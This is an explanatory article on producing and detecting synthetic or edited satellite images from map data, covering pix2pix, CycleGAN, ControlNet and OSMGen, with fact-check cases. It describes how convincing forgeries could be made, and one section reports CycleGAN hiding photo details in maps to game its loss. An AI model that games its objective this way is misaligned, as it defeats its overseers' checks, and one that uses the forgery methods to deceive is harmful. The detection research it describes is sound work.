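# Generating and editing satellite images from map data, and the risk of fakes entering intelligence sources

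## Satellite images, map data and the ways an image can be false

A satellite image is a picture of the Earth's surface that software builds from the measurements of a sensor in orbit. Armies and newsrooms use these images to see places they cannot visit, and scientists use them to track changes in crops, cities and ice. Generative models, programs that learn from many example images how to produce new ones, can now turn a map of a town into a realistic satellite image of it. They can also edit a real image, for example by adding a hangar to an airfield or a bomb crater to a street.

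People already use fake satellite images to mislead the public, and fact-checkers have documented many cases. A state might also covertly place a false image in a source that an opponent's analysts trust, which is called injection. The public evidence for injection consists mostly of warnings and scenarios. How serious either danger is depends partly on what a genuine satellite image consists of, which includes more than the visible picture.

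### From sensor to file

Optical satellites record the sunlight that the ground reflects. The main alternative, synthetic aperture radar (SAR), sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. In *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images*, Abady, Cannas and colleagues (2022) describe two ways that optical satellites take pictures. Some, such as WorldView-2 from the American company Maxar, sweep a line of detectors over the ground as they fly, like a flatbed scanner, and software stitches the strips together. Others, such as the SkySat satellites from another American company, Planet, capture overlapping frames, each in a single instant.

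The sensor also records light in separate bands. A panchromatic band records all visible light together and produces a sharp greyscale image. Multispectral bands each record a narrower range, such as blue, red or near-infrared, and have coarser pixels. The European Space Agency's page *Pléiades Neo*, about a current Airbus satellite, lists 30 centimetres of ground per pixel for the panchromatic band and 1.2 metres for the multispectral bands, across a strip 14 kilometres wide.

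The raw readings need correcting before use. Airbus offers four levels of radiometric correction, which adjusts the pixel values. The basic level corrects electronic noise and other sensor faults, the next corrects part of the atmosphere's effect, and a more advanced one removes haze and aerosols as fully as it can. The "display" level irreversibly converts the data into an ordinary red, green and blue picture with pleasing colours and a smaller file size.

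Sharpening combines the two kinds of band. *Pan-sharpening*, from the Belgian Science Policy Office (BELSPO), explains it using an older Pléiades satellite whose colour pixels are 2 metres wide and grey pixels 50 centimetres, so one colour pixel covers the same ground as sixteen grey ones. Software splits the colour image into hue, saturation and intensity, replaces the blurry intensity with the sharp grey image, and converts the result back to colour. The final image looks like a 50-centimetre colour photograph, although no sensor recorded colour at that resolution.

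The next step is georeferencing, which ties pixels to coordinates. Airbus offers three levels of processing. A "primary" image stays close to what the sensor recorded and includes a mathematical model relating its pixels to the ground. A "projected" image is mapped onto the Earth as if the terrain had one fixed altitude, so hills still distort it. An orthorectified image corrects for terrain and camera tilt, so users can measure distances on it as on a map. Other companies use different names for their levels, and according to SatSummit's *Key Concepts*, no accepted standard defines them.

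Finally, the customer receives a package of files. According to *Pléiades Neo*, a page on the online imagery marketplace UP42, a Pléiades Neo package contains the image as a GeoTIFF, a format that carries coordinates, along with a metadata file, masks that mark features such as cloud and water, and a thumbnail. Airbus' *Pléiades Neo User Guide* also covers the image's geometric data, including the angles of the satellite's view and the sun.

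Most people see a screenshot of something like the display version instead of that package, with three colours, 256 brightness levels for each, no near-infrared and no metadata. The sensor records 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 levels. A forger who wants to fool the public therefore has much less to imitate than one whose target orders the whole product.

Some genuine satellite images are already close to synthetic. Airbus sells a version of its Pléiades Neo images in which a machine learning model resamples the 30-centimetre pixels to 15 centimetres. ESA says the model does this "without introducing any fake data". Abady and colleagues, however, class an image as synthetic or manipulated if its content does not come directly from a sensor's observation. They include images produced by colourisation and cloud removal, however harmless the purpose. By that definition the sharpened Pléiades Neo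 images are at least a doubtful case, because the model produces four pixels for every one that the sensor measured.

### What one pixel covers

The figures of 30 centimetres and 1.2 metres are ground sample distances, meaning the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Introduction to Satellite Imagery*, from the Polar Geospatial Center, defines the term more precisely as the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. At 0.5 metres per pixel, a 40-metre airliner is 80 pixels long, enough to show wings, engines and a tail. In the sharpest bands of Sentinel-2, a European satellite pair whose images are free, each pixel covers 10 metres and the same aircraft is 4 pixels long. On the American Landsat satellites, at 30 metres per pixel, it is only one or two pixels long, too few to show its shape.

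Ground sample distance therefore determines how much detail a forger has to get right. At 0.5 metres, a fake airliner needs a plausible shape and a shadow that falls in the right direction. At 10 metres, a few bright pixels would be enough, but they would also be very weak evidence of an airliner.

### Map data and training pairs

To learn how a map relates to an image, a model needs many examples of both for the same places. The maps usually come from OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free map of the world that volunteers build.

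Map data takes two forms. A raster tile is an image file showing a small square of the map, already drawn, as OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tiles* explains. Vector data is a list of shapes with coordinates and labels, which software still has to draw. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements* defines nodes as points with a latitude and longitude, ways as lines or outlines, and relations as descriptions of how other elements work together. Tags describe what each element represents, such as whether an outline is a school or a warehouse.

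Tiles follow a numbering scheme that makes matching easy. According to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Slippy map tilenames*, a standard tile is 256 by 256 pixels, and at zoom level z the world map is a square of 2<sup>z</sup> by 2<sup>z</sup> tiles. For a place at a given longitude and latitude, in degrees, the tile's column and row are the whole-number parts of

column = 2<sup>z</sup> × (longitude + 180) / 360

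row = 2<sup>z</sup> × (1 − ln(tan(latitude) + 1/cos(latitude)) / π) / 2

The wiki's example is the Hachiko statue in Tokyo, which at zoom 18 falls in column 232,798 and row 103,246. A tile there is about 124 metres across, so each pixel covers a little under half a metre, close to the detail of a good commercial satellite image. If an image provider cuts its pictures along the same grid, the map tile and the image tile with those numbers show the same patch of Tokyo. A program can collect such pairs for a whole city without any hand labelling.

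Matching also works with vector data. Kaiser, Wegner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Aerial Image Segmentation from Online Maps*, downloaded aerial images from Google Maps and the coordinates of buildings and roads from OSM. They converted the coordinates into pixel positions and drew the building outlines there. OSM stores only the centre line of a road, so they worked out an average width for each class of road and drew the roads at that width.

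The labels were free but somewhat inaccurate. Road edges were off by about 11 pixels on average, for roads about 100 pixels wide. Tall buildings leaned over their neighbours in the images because Google had corrected only for the height of the bare ground. Some maps or images were out of date. Kaiser and colleagues found that a network could still learn well from such pairs, but needed substantially more of them than it would with careful hand labels.

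Pairs of satellite images and maps intended for training models to turn images into maps can also train models to turn maps into images. Most of these models are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. A GAN trains a generator network against a second network that tries to tell the generator's output from real images. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Conditioning means steering either type with an input such as a map, text, a location or a date.

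Much of this research has ordinary purposes. In *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, a set of slides from a Princeton workshop, Glaser (2023) asks whether synthetic images could improve the algorithms that search real ones, and whether they could show how much satellites are able to monitor. *Generative AI for Urban Planning* (2025) presents a diffusion model for city planners that draws a satellite view of a district from its land use, roads and water. Both planners and members of the public often preferred its images to real ones. *Generative AI for urban planning* (2026), from the University of Florida, produces the land-use map and the satellite image together from a phrase such as "high-density development". Synthetic images could also fill in years when no satellite photographed a place, as long as they are clearly labelled.

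### Four kinds of falsehood

False geography long predates generated satellite images. Mapmakers have long put invented "paper towns" on their maps to catch people who copied them, and an official Michigan highway map of the 1970s included the fictional towns of Beatosu and Goblu, according to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021). A model that generates satellite images from a map would presumably include the map's fictional towns.

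The easiest way to deceive people with a satellite image is to leave the pixels alone and change the caption. During the Iran war of 2026, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted two pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) established that the "after" picture was AI-generated. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image, but it showed an American naval base in Bahrain. No test of its pixels could have exposed the wrong location, because they were unaltered, so the error could be found only by comparing the image with others of the two places.

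A conventional edit changes part of a real image with ordinary software, by blurring a patch, painting over it, copying one part of the picture onto another, or pasting in content from a different image (a splice). Mapping services have done this for years to hide things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) lists several cases, including the Russian service Yandex blurring more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, and a Dutch company selling the federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base. Most such edits are easy to spot, because a blur draws attention to what it covers and another platform often shows the same site unblurred.

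A generative edit also starts from a real image, but a model supplies the new content and fits it to the surroundings. When the user marks a region for the model to fill, the technique is called inpainting. In July 2026 the federation's analyst made a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, using a feature Google had just added to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what should appear there. Google withdrew the feature a day after launching it, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Before the withdrawal, NPR's reporters had easily produced images of a flooded US Capitol and a burning Kharg Island, in Iran.

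In a wholly synthetic image the model produces every pixel, but the place shown can still be real. A team led by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, had a model render the map of a Tacoma neighbourhood in the visual style of other cities. The Seattle version had low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings that cast dark shadows. Both kept roughly the real roads and building positions, so anyone who checked the street plan against a map would have found that it matched.

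The term "synthetic satellite image" applies only to this last kind. An edited satellite image is a real one in which someone has added, removed or changed something, by any means. The later sections mostly concern generative edits and wholly synthetic images, because the new models made these easy. They also cover false captions and conventional edits, which can often achieve the same result with less effort.

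### Why people believe overhead images

Zhao suggested in 2021 that the public would rather believe satellite images are authentic because professionals or governments produce most of them, as Freethink's *Can we stop “deepfake geography”?* reports. The open-source analyst Brady Africk told DW that many people assume something so complex to capture must also be hard to fake, but "there's no such link". Although putting a camera in orbit is expensive, altering a copy of its picture costs no more than altering any other photograph.

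Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" for verifying events because it is hard to fake. Part of his reason is that companies and institutions usually control the images, but that control protects the delivery of an image more than its pixels. An investigator who gets an image directly from the company that took it still has this protection, while someone looking at a screenshot on social media does not and may not know it.

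The other explanation is that satellite images are unfamiliar. People have seen thousands of faces and can tell when one looks odd, but few know what an oil terminal looks like from 600 kilometres up. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, told DW that if someone changes a small detail in a satellite image, "most likely nobody will notice". The University of Washington researchers thought a casual viewer of the fake Tacoma images might put even the strange colours and shadows down to poor image quality.

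A test with untrained viewers partly supports this. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) had people judge 836 overhead images, about a quarter of them real and the rest from three generation methods. They judged 158 of the 210 real images (75%) to be real, along with 57% of the images from one method, 55% from another and 33% from the third. The viewers could tell some difference, but they also mistook real images for fakes. In an even mix of real images and those from the 55% method, more than a third of the pictures they called fake would have been real.

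The risk may be greater with unusual subjects. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024) found that generated images of such objects looked authentic enough for users to take them as real, and argues that misinformation spreads more easily when people do not know the subject. It also found that automatic scores of image quality disagreed with human judgement, so a model's good score is weak evidence that its images would fool anyone. Both studies tested laypeople, not trained image analysts, and used generators from 2024 or earlier. Newer generators probably fool laypeople more often.

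## Translating maps into images with adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks were the first widely used method for turning maps into overhead images. Diffusion models have since largely replaced them. They still matter because researchers used them for the best-known experiment with fake satellite images, and their weaknesses show what later models had to improve on.

### Pix2pix and matched pairs

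Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, presented pix2pix, a program that learns from matched pairs of pictures to convert one kind into another. It could colour greyscale photographs, turn sketches of handbags into product pictures, or turn maps into aerial photographs. To train it on maps, the team at the University of California, Berkeley, scraped 1,096 examples from Google Maps in and around New York City. They split the area into training and test parts at its median latitude, with a buffer between them so that no training pixel appeared in the test.

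In each training step, the generator receives a map tile of 256 by 256 pixels and produces an image of the same size. The second network, called the discriminator, then receives the map tile and either the real aerial photograph of that place or the generator's image, and estimates the probability that the image is real. Software adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, then adjusts the generator to make its next images harder to tell from real ones. For the maps, the team ran through the whole training set 200 times.

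Because the discriminator also receives the map, a convincing image of the wrong street counts as a fake. To test how much this matters, the team trained a version on street scenes and gave its discriminator only the image. The generator then produced nearly the same picture whatever the input.

With x for the map, y for the real photograph and z for some random noise, the full objective is

G* = arg min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> L<sub>cGAN</sub>(G, D) + λ L<sub>L1</sub>(G)

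L<sub>cGAN</sub>(G, D) = E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

L<sub>L1</sub>(G) = E[‖y − G(x, z)‖<sub>1</sub>]

Here E means the average over the training examples, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the image is real. The adversarial term, L<sub>cGAN</sub>, is high when the discriminator gives real images a value near 1 and generated ones a value near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this term and the generator to lower it. The L1 term adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the generated image and the real photograph. The weight λ, which the team set to 100, determines how much the L1 term counts.

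Each term corrects a fault in the other. A map shows where a building stands but not what colour its roof is. The L1 term is lowest when the generator picks the median of the plausible colours, so on its own it produces greyish, blurry roofs. Real photographs seldom look like that, so the adversarial term pushes the generator towards a definite colour and sharp edges. On its own, the adversarial term gave sharp pictures with visible flaws, and adding the L1 term reduced those flaws.

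The sharpness of the images is therefore not evidence of their accuracy. Details the map leaves out, such as roof colours, trees and parked cars, are guesses based on what usually appears in such places around New York. The generator also produces almost the same image from a given map every time, because it learned to ignore the random noise. When the team added randomness by randomly switching off parts of the network instead, the images still varied only slightly.

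Isola and colleagues tested whether the images could fool people by showing about 50 online workers pairs of pictures, one real and one generated, for one second each. The workers then had to pick the fake, with 10 practice rounds and 40 that counted. They mistook the generated aerial photograph for the real one in 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.8% for a version trained on the L1 term alone. If the fakes were perfect, workers would mistake them for real photographs 50% of the time. When the model turned photographs into maps instead, the figure was 6.1%, possibly because small errors stand out more in the rigid lines of a map than in the clutter of an aerial photograph.

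The pictures were small, yet people usually spotted the fake after looking for one second. An analyst who could zoom in and study an image for an hour would presumably do far better. But the method needed little computing power. Training on 400 pictures of building fronts took less than two hours on a single graphics card, and the finished models produced each image in well under a second.

### CycleGAN and unmatched collections

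Pix2pix needs a matching photograph for every map. Three of its developers soon removed that requirement with CycleGAN, described in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017). CycleGAN learns from a collection of maps and a separate collection of photographs, without information about which map belongs to which photograph.

Without matched pairs there is no correct photograph to compare with, so the L1 term of pix2pix is unavailable. The adversarial term is too weak to do the job alone. It rewards any realistic photograph, so a generator could answer the map of a suburb with a picture of a harbour. CycleGAN deals with this by training two generators at once. G turns maps into photographs and F turns photographs into maps, and each has its own discriminator. The cycle-consistency loss then compares every picture with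 what comes back after a round trip:

L<sub>cyc</sub>(G, F) = E[‖F(G(x)) − x‖<sub>1</sub>] + E[‖G(F(y)) − y‖<sub>1</sub>]

Cycle consistency resembles checking a translation by translating it back. If an English sentence is translated into French and comes back as a different English sentence, something went wrong. The full objective adds the two adversarial terms to the cycle-consistency loss, which the team weighted by 10.

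In a similar test with online workers, CycleGAN's aerial photographs passed as real in 26.8% of trials, while those from four other methods for unmatched pictures passed in 2.1% at most. The 26.8% is not comparable with pix2pix's 18.9%, because the team prepared the real images differently and recruited other workers. In a fairer comparison, with both programs trained on 512-pixel images, CycleGAN scored 37.5% and pix2pix 33.9%. The difference was within the margins of error, so training without matched pairs apparently did not make the images less realistic.

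CycleGAN's pictures matched their inputs less accurately than pix2pix's. The team had both programs draw street scenes from labelled outlines, then ran recognition software on the results. The software assigned the intended label to 71% of the pixels in pix2pix's pictures but only 52% in CycleGAN's. CycleGAN was good at changing colours and textures but poor at changing shapes. When the team used it to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered them. This weakness matters less for maps, because the map already contains the outlines of roads and buildings.

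### Photographs hidden inside the maps

Zhu and colleagues noticed that translating an aerial photograph into a map and back often produced an image surprisingly close to the original, although the map contained far less information than the photograph. The close match seemed to show that the model had learned how maps and photographs correspond.

Nine months later, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed that CycleGAN was hiding details of the aerial photograph in the map it generated. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place. When they increased the local contrast of the map, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.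 One generator was storing the details in tiny variations of the map's colours, which the other used to reconstruct the photograph.

They then tested how fragile the pattern was. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth changes to the map, spread over several pixels, had little effect, which suggests most of the information about the photograph was in the faint pattern rather than in the visible roads and buildings.

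The training did not prevent the model from hiding the photograph in the map. The discriminator checked whether the map looked realistic, and the cycle-consistency loss measured how closely the photograph could be reconstructed from it. A map containing a hidden photograph could satisfy both. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this a loophole, since the model could satisfy the constraint without learning which groups of pixels represent a building.

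Reconstruction is therefore a poor way to judge such a model. Someone making a synthetic satellite image starts with an ordinary map, which has no photograph hidden in it, so the generator has to invent the roofs. A low reconstruction error is almost no evidence that it can do this well. It is better to show people images made from ordinary maps, as both Berkeley teams did, or to check whether other software can find the mapped roads and buildings in those images.

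The hidden pattern also made the model easy to manipulate. Chu and colleagues could add a faint signal to almost any map, leaving it visibly unchanged, and make the generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice. They recommended changing the cycle-consistency loss before anyone used it in serious applications.

### Tacoma in the look of Seattle and Beijing

The experiment that made fake satellite images a public topic, described in *Deep fake geography?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), used CycleGAN. In 2019 Todd Myers, an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had warned that people were already using GANs to manipulate satellite scenes. The team took the warning seriously but found no published or easily accessible example of such an image, so they made their own to test a detector on. Two members, Xu and Zhao, had already tried the idea on a smaller city,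 giving the map of Corvallis, Oregon, the look of New York, Seattle and Beijing.

For the new study, the team downloaded street maps from the mapping company CartoDB and the matching images from Google Earth. Abady and colleagues report 1,196 pairs for Seattle, 1,122 for Beijing and 758 for Tacoma. To produce the fake views of Tacoma, the team trained a CycleGAN on the maps and images of either Seattle or Beijing, then gave it the map of Tacoma. CycleGAN does not use the matching between maps and images, but the team had matched pairs, so it could probably also have trained pix2pix on the Beijing pairs and applied it to Tacoma.

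The images are fairly coarse. They come from zoom level 16. *Deep Fake Geography*, a set of conference slides (Zhao, 2022), gives the resolution at this level as 2.4 metres per pixel, which is the value at the equator. At Tacoma's latitude, a pixel on the standard tile grid would be about 1.6 metres across, and a whole tile about 415 metres. Houses and large trees are visible at that scale, but a car is only two or three pixels long.

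The finished data set has 4,032 real images of the three cities and 4,032 fake ones, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who later used it to test their own detector in *Geo-DefakeHop* (2024). To separate real from fake, Zhao's team calculated 26 features of each image, in three groups. Spatial features describe qualities such as texture and sharpness, histogram features describe how often each colour or brightness occurs, and frequency features describe patterns that repeat at regular intervals, which GANs tend to leave behind. The team then classified the images with a support vector machine, a standard program for finding the boundary between two groups of examples.

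Chen and colleagues report the following scores for this detector. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78.2% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Histogram | 72.9% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| Frequency | 49.1% | 100% | 65.8% |
| Spatial and histogram | 82.8% | 91.2% | 86.8% |
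| All three | 82.7% | 91.9% | 87.1% |

The frequency features look worthless on their own. A recall of 100% with a precision of 49% means the detector called practically every image fake, and doing that on any evenly split set gives an F1 of 67%. Most of the useful information was in colour and texture, which fits the odd colours the researchers noticed in the fakes.

Other accounts report higher scores for the detector. Freethink reported that it caught 94% of the fakes, and Abady and colleagues list an F1 of 95.3%. It is unclear why the figures differ so much. If the lower figures are right, the detector would wrongly flag about one real image in five. In a collection of 1,000 images with 10 fakes, it would flag 9 of the fakes and about 190 genuine images, which is too many false alarms for most uses.

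The detector was also trained on the output of only one model, at one resolution, in three cities. When Chen and colleagues trained the same method on fakes from two newer GANs, its F1 fell to about 70%, hardly better than the score from labelling every image fake. A later data set, *DeepSatellite*, drew on more sources, with fakes from pix2pix, CycleGAN and three other GANs, and real images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat as well as Google Earth.

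Zhao and colleagues thought that fakes of this kind were inevitable, just as small distortions are inevitable in maps, which have to simplify. They called for early detection, plans to deal with fakes, and a more critical public attitude to maps and satellite images. Zhao published the training data, the fakes and the detection code online as *Fake Satellite Imagery* (2020). By 2022 Zhao was also proposing a detection service for social media platforms and a public website for checking satellite images.

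The experiment supports part of this warning. It showed that a small university team could produce thousands of plausible fakes from public maps, public images and published software. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because few adversaries would want to make Tacoma look like Beijing. They would want to show a particular hangar on a particular airfield, in an image good enough to convince someone who knows the place, and Zhao's images fell far short of that.

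### Resolution, texture and seams

The most obvious limit is image size. Pix2pix and CycleGAN worked with tiles 256 or 512 pixels wide, far smaller than a commercial satellite image. A Pléiades Neo satellite captures a strip 14 kilometres wide at 30 centimetres per pixel, and a square scene of that width would take more than 33,000 of the 256-pixel tiles. The models' output also has at most three colour channels, with no near-infrared band.

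Chen and colleagues argue that GANs reproduce the coarse structure of a scene well but handle edges and complex textures poorly, and that the fixed size of their internal filters can leave regular patterns in the image. They also compared sets of generated and real images using FID, a common measure on which lower scores are better. Zhao's fakes scored 135 for Beijing and 175 for Seattle, while two newer GANs scored between 42 and 56 for the same cities. The newer models had an easier task because they drew smaller images from scratch and had no map to follow. Even so, the gap suggests that Zhao's images were an easy benchmark for the detectors that researchers later tested on them.

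The discriminator's design causes part of the texture problem. In both programs, it scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averages the results. When Isola and colleagues tried 16-pixel patches, the images showed visible tiling, and scoring the whole image at once gave no visible improvement over 70-pixel patches. But at half a metre per pixel, a 70-pixel patch covers only 35 metres, which is shorter than a 40-metre airliner. The adversarial term therefore cannot directly penalise shadows that point in different directions in opposite corners of the image.

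Isola and colleagues also list flaws in sparse parts of the input and difficulty with unusual inputs among the common failures of pix2pix. A map of a desert missile site, with one road and a few buildings, would be both sparse and unusual for a model trained on New York.

Finally, neither objective compares a tile with its neighbours. Roads should continue across the edge, because the map fixes where they run, but a roof that two tiles share may be red in one and grey in the other. Both programs also rescale their internal values using the statistics of each tile, so the same building can look different depending on what else is in the tile. A generator can process somewhat larger tiles than it trained on, which leaves fewer seams, but a forger assembling a whole city would still have to find and repair the rest.

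## Diffusion models steered by maps, place and text

Diffusion models produce finer texture than adversarial networks, and they can make many different images from one map, whereas pix2pix made almost the same image every time. A user can also steer them with several inputs at once, such as a map, a sentence, a pair of coordinates and a date. Most of the systems below build on Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator trained on a huge collection of ordinary pictures and captions.

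### From noise to an image

Training starts with a real image, which an encoder network compresses into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. A decoder network can turn latents back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion, each cell of the grid represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the main network has far less to process than if it worked on pixels directly.

Software then mixes random noise into the latent, using a standard formula that Ziashahabi, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) explain in *OSMGen*. If x<sub>0</sub> is the clean latent and ε is the noise, the noisy latent at step t is

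x<sub>t</sub> = √a<sub>t</sub> x<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − a<sub>t</sub>) ε

The value a<sub>t</sub> falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.25, for example, the formula adds the image at half strength to noise at 87% strength.

The main network receives the noisy latent, the step number and a condition c, such as a map or a caption, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average squared error:

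L = E[‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t, c)‖<sup>2</sup>]

Here ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's estimate, and E is the average over training images, steps and random noise. Training uses no discriminator, and no term in the loss measures whether the image matches the map. The network learns to use the map because doing so improves its estimate. For example, a road is invisible in a very noisy latent, but a network given the road's position can better separate the road from the noise. Features that rarely appear in the training maps presumably have less influence.

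To make a new image, software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and the process repeats about 50 times. The decoder then converts the clean latent into pixels. A different random start gives a different image, even with the same map.

Classifier-free guidance makes the condition count for more. At each step the network makes one prediction with the condition and one without it (∅), and the software mixes them:

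ε̂ = ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t, ∅) + s [ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t, c) − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t, ∅)]

The guidance scale s determines the mixture. At 0 the condition has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary conditioned prediction, and above 1 the formula exaggerates the difference the condition makes. *Beyond Edge Maps* (Prasain, 2026), a study of generated images of Nepal, used a scale of 7.5. Strong guidance usually makes the images somewhat less varied and can make colours look unnatural.

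### Attaching a map with ControlNet

Stable Diffusion accepts text but not maps. Retraining all of it on a few thousand satellite tiles could make it memorise those tiles and lose much of what it had learned from ordinary pictures. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ControlNet, which avoids this by leaving the original network unchanged and training a copy of part of it.

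The copy contains the layers that analyse the noisy latent. For one block of layers F, with frozen settings θ and a trainable copy of them θ<sub>c</sub>, the combined output is

y = F(x; θ) + Z<sub>2</sub>(F(x + Z<sub>1</sub>(c); θ<sub>c</sub>))

The map c passes through the small layer Z<sub>1</sub>, then through the copied block together with the latent x, and enters the original network through a second small layer, Z<sub>2</sub>. The weights in both small layers start at zero, so the second half of the formula is also zero at first and Stable Diffusion works exactly as before. Training then gradually increases the map's influence, as far as this reduces the loss.

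This makes it possible to train a map-steered generator with little computing power. Prasain, at Tribhuvan University in Nepal, trained two such copies on 3,903 pairs of maps and images, using two modest graphics cards in an online computing service.

### Scotland from map tiles

Espinosa and Crowley (2023), in *Generate Your Own Scotland*, were among the first to combine ControlNet with OpenStreetMap. They paired standard OSM tiles with images of the same ground from World Imagery, a free online service. At Scotland's latitude and the zoom level they chose, each pixel is about 0.67 metres across. They built two data sets, one with 78,414 training pairs from mainland Scotland, which is mostly rural, and one with 68,195 from the Central Belt, which includes Edinburgh and Glasgow.

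Every pair had the same caption, an instruction to convert the map into its satellite view, so the captions contained no information about individual places. Training took about 8 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards, and the finished model made an image in two or three seconds.

The model turned a single map into images with different seasons, lighting and farm activity. That variety is useful for training other software. It also shows how much the map does not specify, since an area marked as farmland could be green, ploughed or harvested. The training images limited the detail of the generated images, which were visibly sharper when Espinosa and Crowley used an older, sharper version of World Imagery.

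The model was poor at drawing large multi-lane roads, junctions, overpasses and railways. It sometimes drew rivers as roads, and once turned a large body of water into a building, possibly because the water had straight edges. Espinosa and Crowley blame a shortage of such features in the training data. These errors would help an analyst spot a fake, since roads, rivers and railways are obvious things to compare with a map. But the evidence for the model's strengths and weaknesses is a selection of example images, with no scores.

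In a poster of the same name, Espinosa and Crowley also tried British maps from 1888. No satellite photographs exist from that time, so they paired the maps with modern images of the same ground. Many features no longer matched after more than a century, yet the generated images closely followed the layout of the old maps. A model can evidently learn what a map symbol usually looks like from above even when many individual pairs are wrong. The generated views of the Victorian landscape are plausible, but there are no photographs to check their details against.

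### Adding text, location and date

*GeoSynth* (Sastry, Khanal and colleagues, 2024) adds a location and a caption to the map tile, because the tile alone does not determine whether a suburb looks like Iowa or California. The team, at Washington University in St. Louis, collected 90,305 pairs of maps and images near ten large American cities and kept 44,848 after removing those that showed only bare earth, water or forest. The images are 512 pixels wide, at about 0.6 metres per pixel. LLaVA, an image-description model, generated the captions.

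The team encoded location with SatCLIP, a network that converts latitude and longitude into numbers reflecting what satellite images of that region look like. An extra branch, built much like ControlNet, feeds these numbers into Stable Diffusion. During training, the team blanked the captions half the time so that the model would learn from the map even without text.

When only the coordinates were changed, with the same map and random start and no text, the images for Iowa came out greener, those for California drier and those for New York more built up. Adding location improved the FID score from 12.97 to 11.90. However, SatCLIP does not capture fine geographic differences, so it can supply the general look of Iowa but not the appearance of a particular town.

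Text had a stronger effect. The team took one OSM map and asked for ten kinds of land use, making 50 images of each. They then used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to check whether each image showed the requested land use. CLIP's average confidence was 74%, ranging from 52% for a harbour to 93% for a beach. So the same street plan could become a beach, a factory or a car park, depending on the caption. The test did not measure how much of the original street plan survived.

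GeoSynth can also follow an outline drawing that software extracts from a real satellite image. This raised its SSIM score from 0.27 to 0.35. SSIM compares local patterns in the generated image with those in the real one, and identical images score 1. Prasain objects that using the outlines is close to giving the model the answer, since they come from the image it is supposed to produce. The objection holds for anyone who wants to picture a place without a recent photograph, but not for a forger who already has a real image and wants to alter it.

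*DiffusionSat* (2023) uses short captions and the metadata that accompany satellite images, including place and time. The metadata are plentiful because nobody has to label them by hand. According to Ziashahabi and colleagues, the model produces detailed images for different times but fails when the caption asks for several kinds of object. The metadata also influence only the picture's appearance, so an image that suits a certain date and place is not evidence that a satellite passed over that place that day.

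### OSMGen and a warehouse in a field

An ordinary map tile omits much of what OpenStreetMap contains. For instance, a hospital and a block of flats may have the same colour even though their tags differ. OSMGen, from the University of Southern California, therefore reads the raw vector data.

Software turns these data into two masks, images that use colours as labels. The general mask has a few broad categories, such as roads, water, vegetation and buildings. The specific mask has a separate colour for each detailed type, such as a solar farm or storage tank. A small network combines the masks and passes them to ControlNet. SatCLIP encodes the location, a similar network called Date2Vec encodes the date and time, and a caption names the country and main features.

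Ziashahabi and colleagues trained OSMGen on tiles from about 20,000 places around the world, in cities, suburbs and countryside. Changing only the date produced summer and winter versions of the same scene. They reserved about 2,000 places for testing but published only example images, with no scores. The images show roads and buildings in the right positions and recognisable stadiums and storage tanks, but they don't show whether OSMGen is better than GeoSynth or how often it fails.

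Its most distinctive ability is to make matching "before" and "after" images. Suppose a tile at 40 degrees latitude and zoom 18, about 117 metres across, shows a farm field beside a road. A user joins four new corner points in the map data into a rectangle of 60 by 40 metres, or about 131 by 87 pixels, and tags it as a warehouse. Software redraws the masks with the building and adds the warehouse to the caption, leaving the location and date unchanged.

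If the model simply generated a new image from the edited map, the warehouse would appear, but the rest of the field and the road might look different too. OSMGen instead starts from the "before" image and uses DDIM inversion, a method that runs the denoising process approximately backwards. At each step the software first estimates the clean latent:

x̂<sub>0</sub> = (x<sub>t</sub> − √(1 − a<sub>t</sub>) ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, c)) / √a<sub>t</sub>

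It then adds noise, using the original field as the condition:

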